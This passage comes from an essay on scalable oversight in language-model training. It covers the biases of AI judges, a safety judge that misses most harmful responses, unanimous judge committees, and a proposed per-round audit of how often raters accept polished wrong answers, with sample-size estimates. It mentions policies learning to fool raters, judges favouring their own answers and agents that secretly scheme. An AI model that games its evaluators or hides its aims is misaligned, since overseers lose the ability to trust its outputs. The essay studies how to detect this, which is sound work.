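Where no test exists, developers often have a language model judge answers against written criteria. The model doesn't get tired or run short of time, and it can apply the same criteria to millions of answers, but it shares some biases with people. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time but favoured longer answers, as raters often do. The judges also favoured answers in certain positions and answers they had written themselves. Written criteria don't reliably prevent such biases, as the earlier test with Anthropic's principles showed for sycophancy.

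A judge model that usually agrees with people can still make a consistent error. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts with human labels on 200 responses, half of which the model had called safe and half unsafe. The verdicts matched the human labels 93% of the time, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements the model had called a harmful response safe.

That matters more when most responses look safe. Suppose the judge calls 90% of a model's responses safe, and 13% of those are harmful, as in the sample. Then 11.7% of all responses are harmful ones that the judge misses, and about 9.9% are harmful ones that it catches. It misses more than half of the harmful responses, even though it agrees with people 88% of the time.

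*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested committees of judges that accept a database query only when every judge agrees, which it presents as a way to avoid depending on one model's biases. If three judges each accept 30% of wrong answers and err independently, all three accept only 2.7%, but if they all miss the same errors, the committee still accepts 30%. Requiring unanimity also rejects more correct answers. If each judge independently accepts 90% of them, the committee accepts 73%.

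*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that AI judges without a reference answer share a blind spot for polished errors, and that using larger or more varied judges doesn't remove it. The paper recommends making the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's, so that a fluent argument can't guide its first attempt. This works least well on the hardest tasks, because a judge that can't solve the problem has no good answer to compare with the policy's.

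Some tasks have no test and no solution that a judge could work out. Kenton and colleagues give open-ended research and trade-offs between values as examples. Developers can divide such a task into smaller questions, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some of these will be judgement calls on which experts disagree. One of its examples is how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether a new AI agent is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims. Dividing the task still helps if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole.

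### How much of the loop the tests covered

No published experiment seems to have tested any of these remedies in the full loop, where the human raters are fallible and the policy and reward model both change over several rounds.

| Remedy | Closest test | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques | McAleese and colleagues trained many versions of the critic | A policy trained on the assisted labels |
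| Debate | Kenton and colleagues trained the policy and critic together | Human raters and any retraining of the judge |
| Step-level expert labels | Wu and colleagues retrained the verifier in stages | A policy trained against the verifier |
| Corrected demonstrations | Ye and colleagues repeatedly revised the data and retrained the model | A reward model |
| Automatic checks | Kenton and colleagues rewarded correct final answers | Any change to the check during training |
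| AI judges | Kenton and colleagues trained against one judge | Any retraining of the judge |

These gaps matter because a remedy that works on the current policy's answers may fail on the answers the next policy learns to write. The mathematics verifier, for example, got better at judging solutions from models that were not trained to satisfy it.

### An audit in every round

Since nobody knows how well these remedies survive retraining, developers need a way to notice when raters are being fooled. OpenAI's release checks after the GPT-4o episode examine a finished model. An audit in each round could find the problem before the mistaken labels reach the next reward model. It would work like this:

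1. Draw a random sample of the new policy's answers to prompts kept out of training.
2. Have experts with sources and no time limit decide which answers are wrong.
3. Mix the wrong answers with correct ones and give them to ordinary raters under their usual conditions.
4. Report the raters' false positive rate beside the policy's approval rate and accuracy.

This is similar to repeating Wen and colleagues' measurements every round. If raters normally compare answers, developers can pair each wrong answer with a correct one and count how often raters prefer the wrong one. That count shows directly whether the next reward model will favour polished errors.

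Approval can't replace the false positive rate, because approval also rises when the policy improves. But the false positive rate can rise even when raters accept no more wrong answers than before. Suppose half of a policy's answers are wrong and raters accept a fifth of those. If training then fixes every error that raters catch and no others, the false positive rate rises from 20% to 100%, while the wrong answers that raters accept stay at 10% of all answers. Developers should therefore report that share as well.

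The cost depends on how small a change the audit has to detect. To compare false positive rates p₁ and p₂ between two rounds, the number of wrong answers needed in each is about

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p is the average of the two rates. The factor 1.96 sets a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change (80% power). For a rise from 30% to 40%, n is about 355. Experts have to check many more answers than that to find 355 wrong ones.

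| Rise in false positive rate | Wrong answers per round | Answers to check if 30% are wrong | Answers to check if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 35% | about 1,380 | about 4,600 | about 13,800 |
| 30% to 40% | about 355 | about 1,180 | about 3,550 |
| 30% to 50% | about 93 | about 310 | about 930 |

Contractors reviewing code for CriticGPT took 50 minutes per answer. At that rate, checking 1,180 answers takes nearly 1,000 hours, and checking 3,550 takes nearly 3,000. The audit takes longer as the policy improves, because wrong answers become harder to find. A smaller audit can give false reassurance. With 100 wrong answers per round, a developer would miss a rise from 30% to 40% about two times in three.

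Developers can reduce the work by pooling data from earlier rounds in which the rate was stable. If they knew the old rate exactly, about 170 wrong answers from the new round would be enough. They could also plant errors in correct answers, as the CriticGPT contractors did, so that they don't have to search for wrong ones. But planted bugs differ from those a model makes naturally, and a policy's most convincing errors may look like neither. If developers instead used a critic to find wrong answers, the audit would cover only errors that the critic can find.

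The experts may also share the raters' mistakes, in which case they will mark wrong answers as correct in the audit. Checking answers against sources or answer keys helps where these exist. Elsewhere, developers can have several experts judge independently and record their disagreements, though this won't reveal an error that all of them make.

An audit stays informative only if developers don't optimise against it. If they train ten policies and release the one with the lowest measured false positive rate, that measurement will probably be below the policy's true rate, because the lowest of ten results is likely to be low partly by chance. Testing the chosen policy on a fresh sample of prompts and answers corrects the estimate, but requires another round of expert checking.
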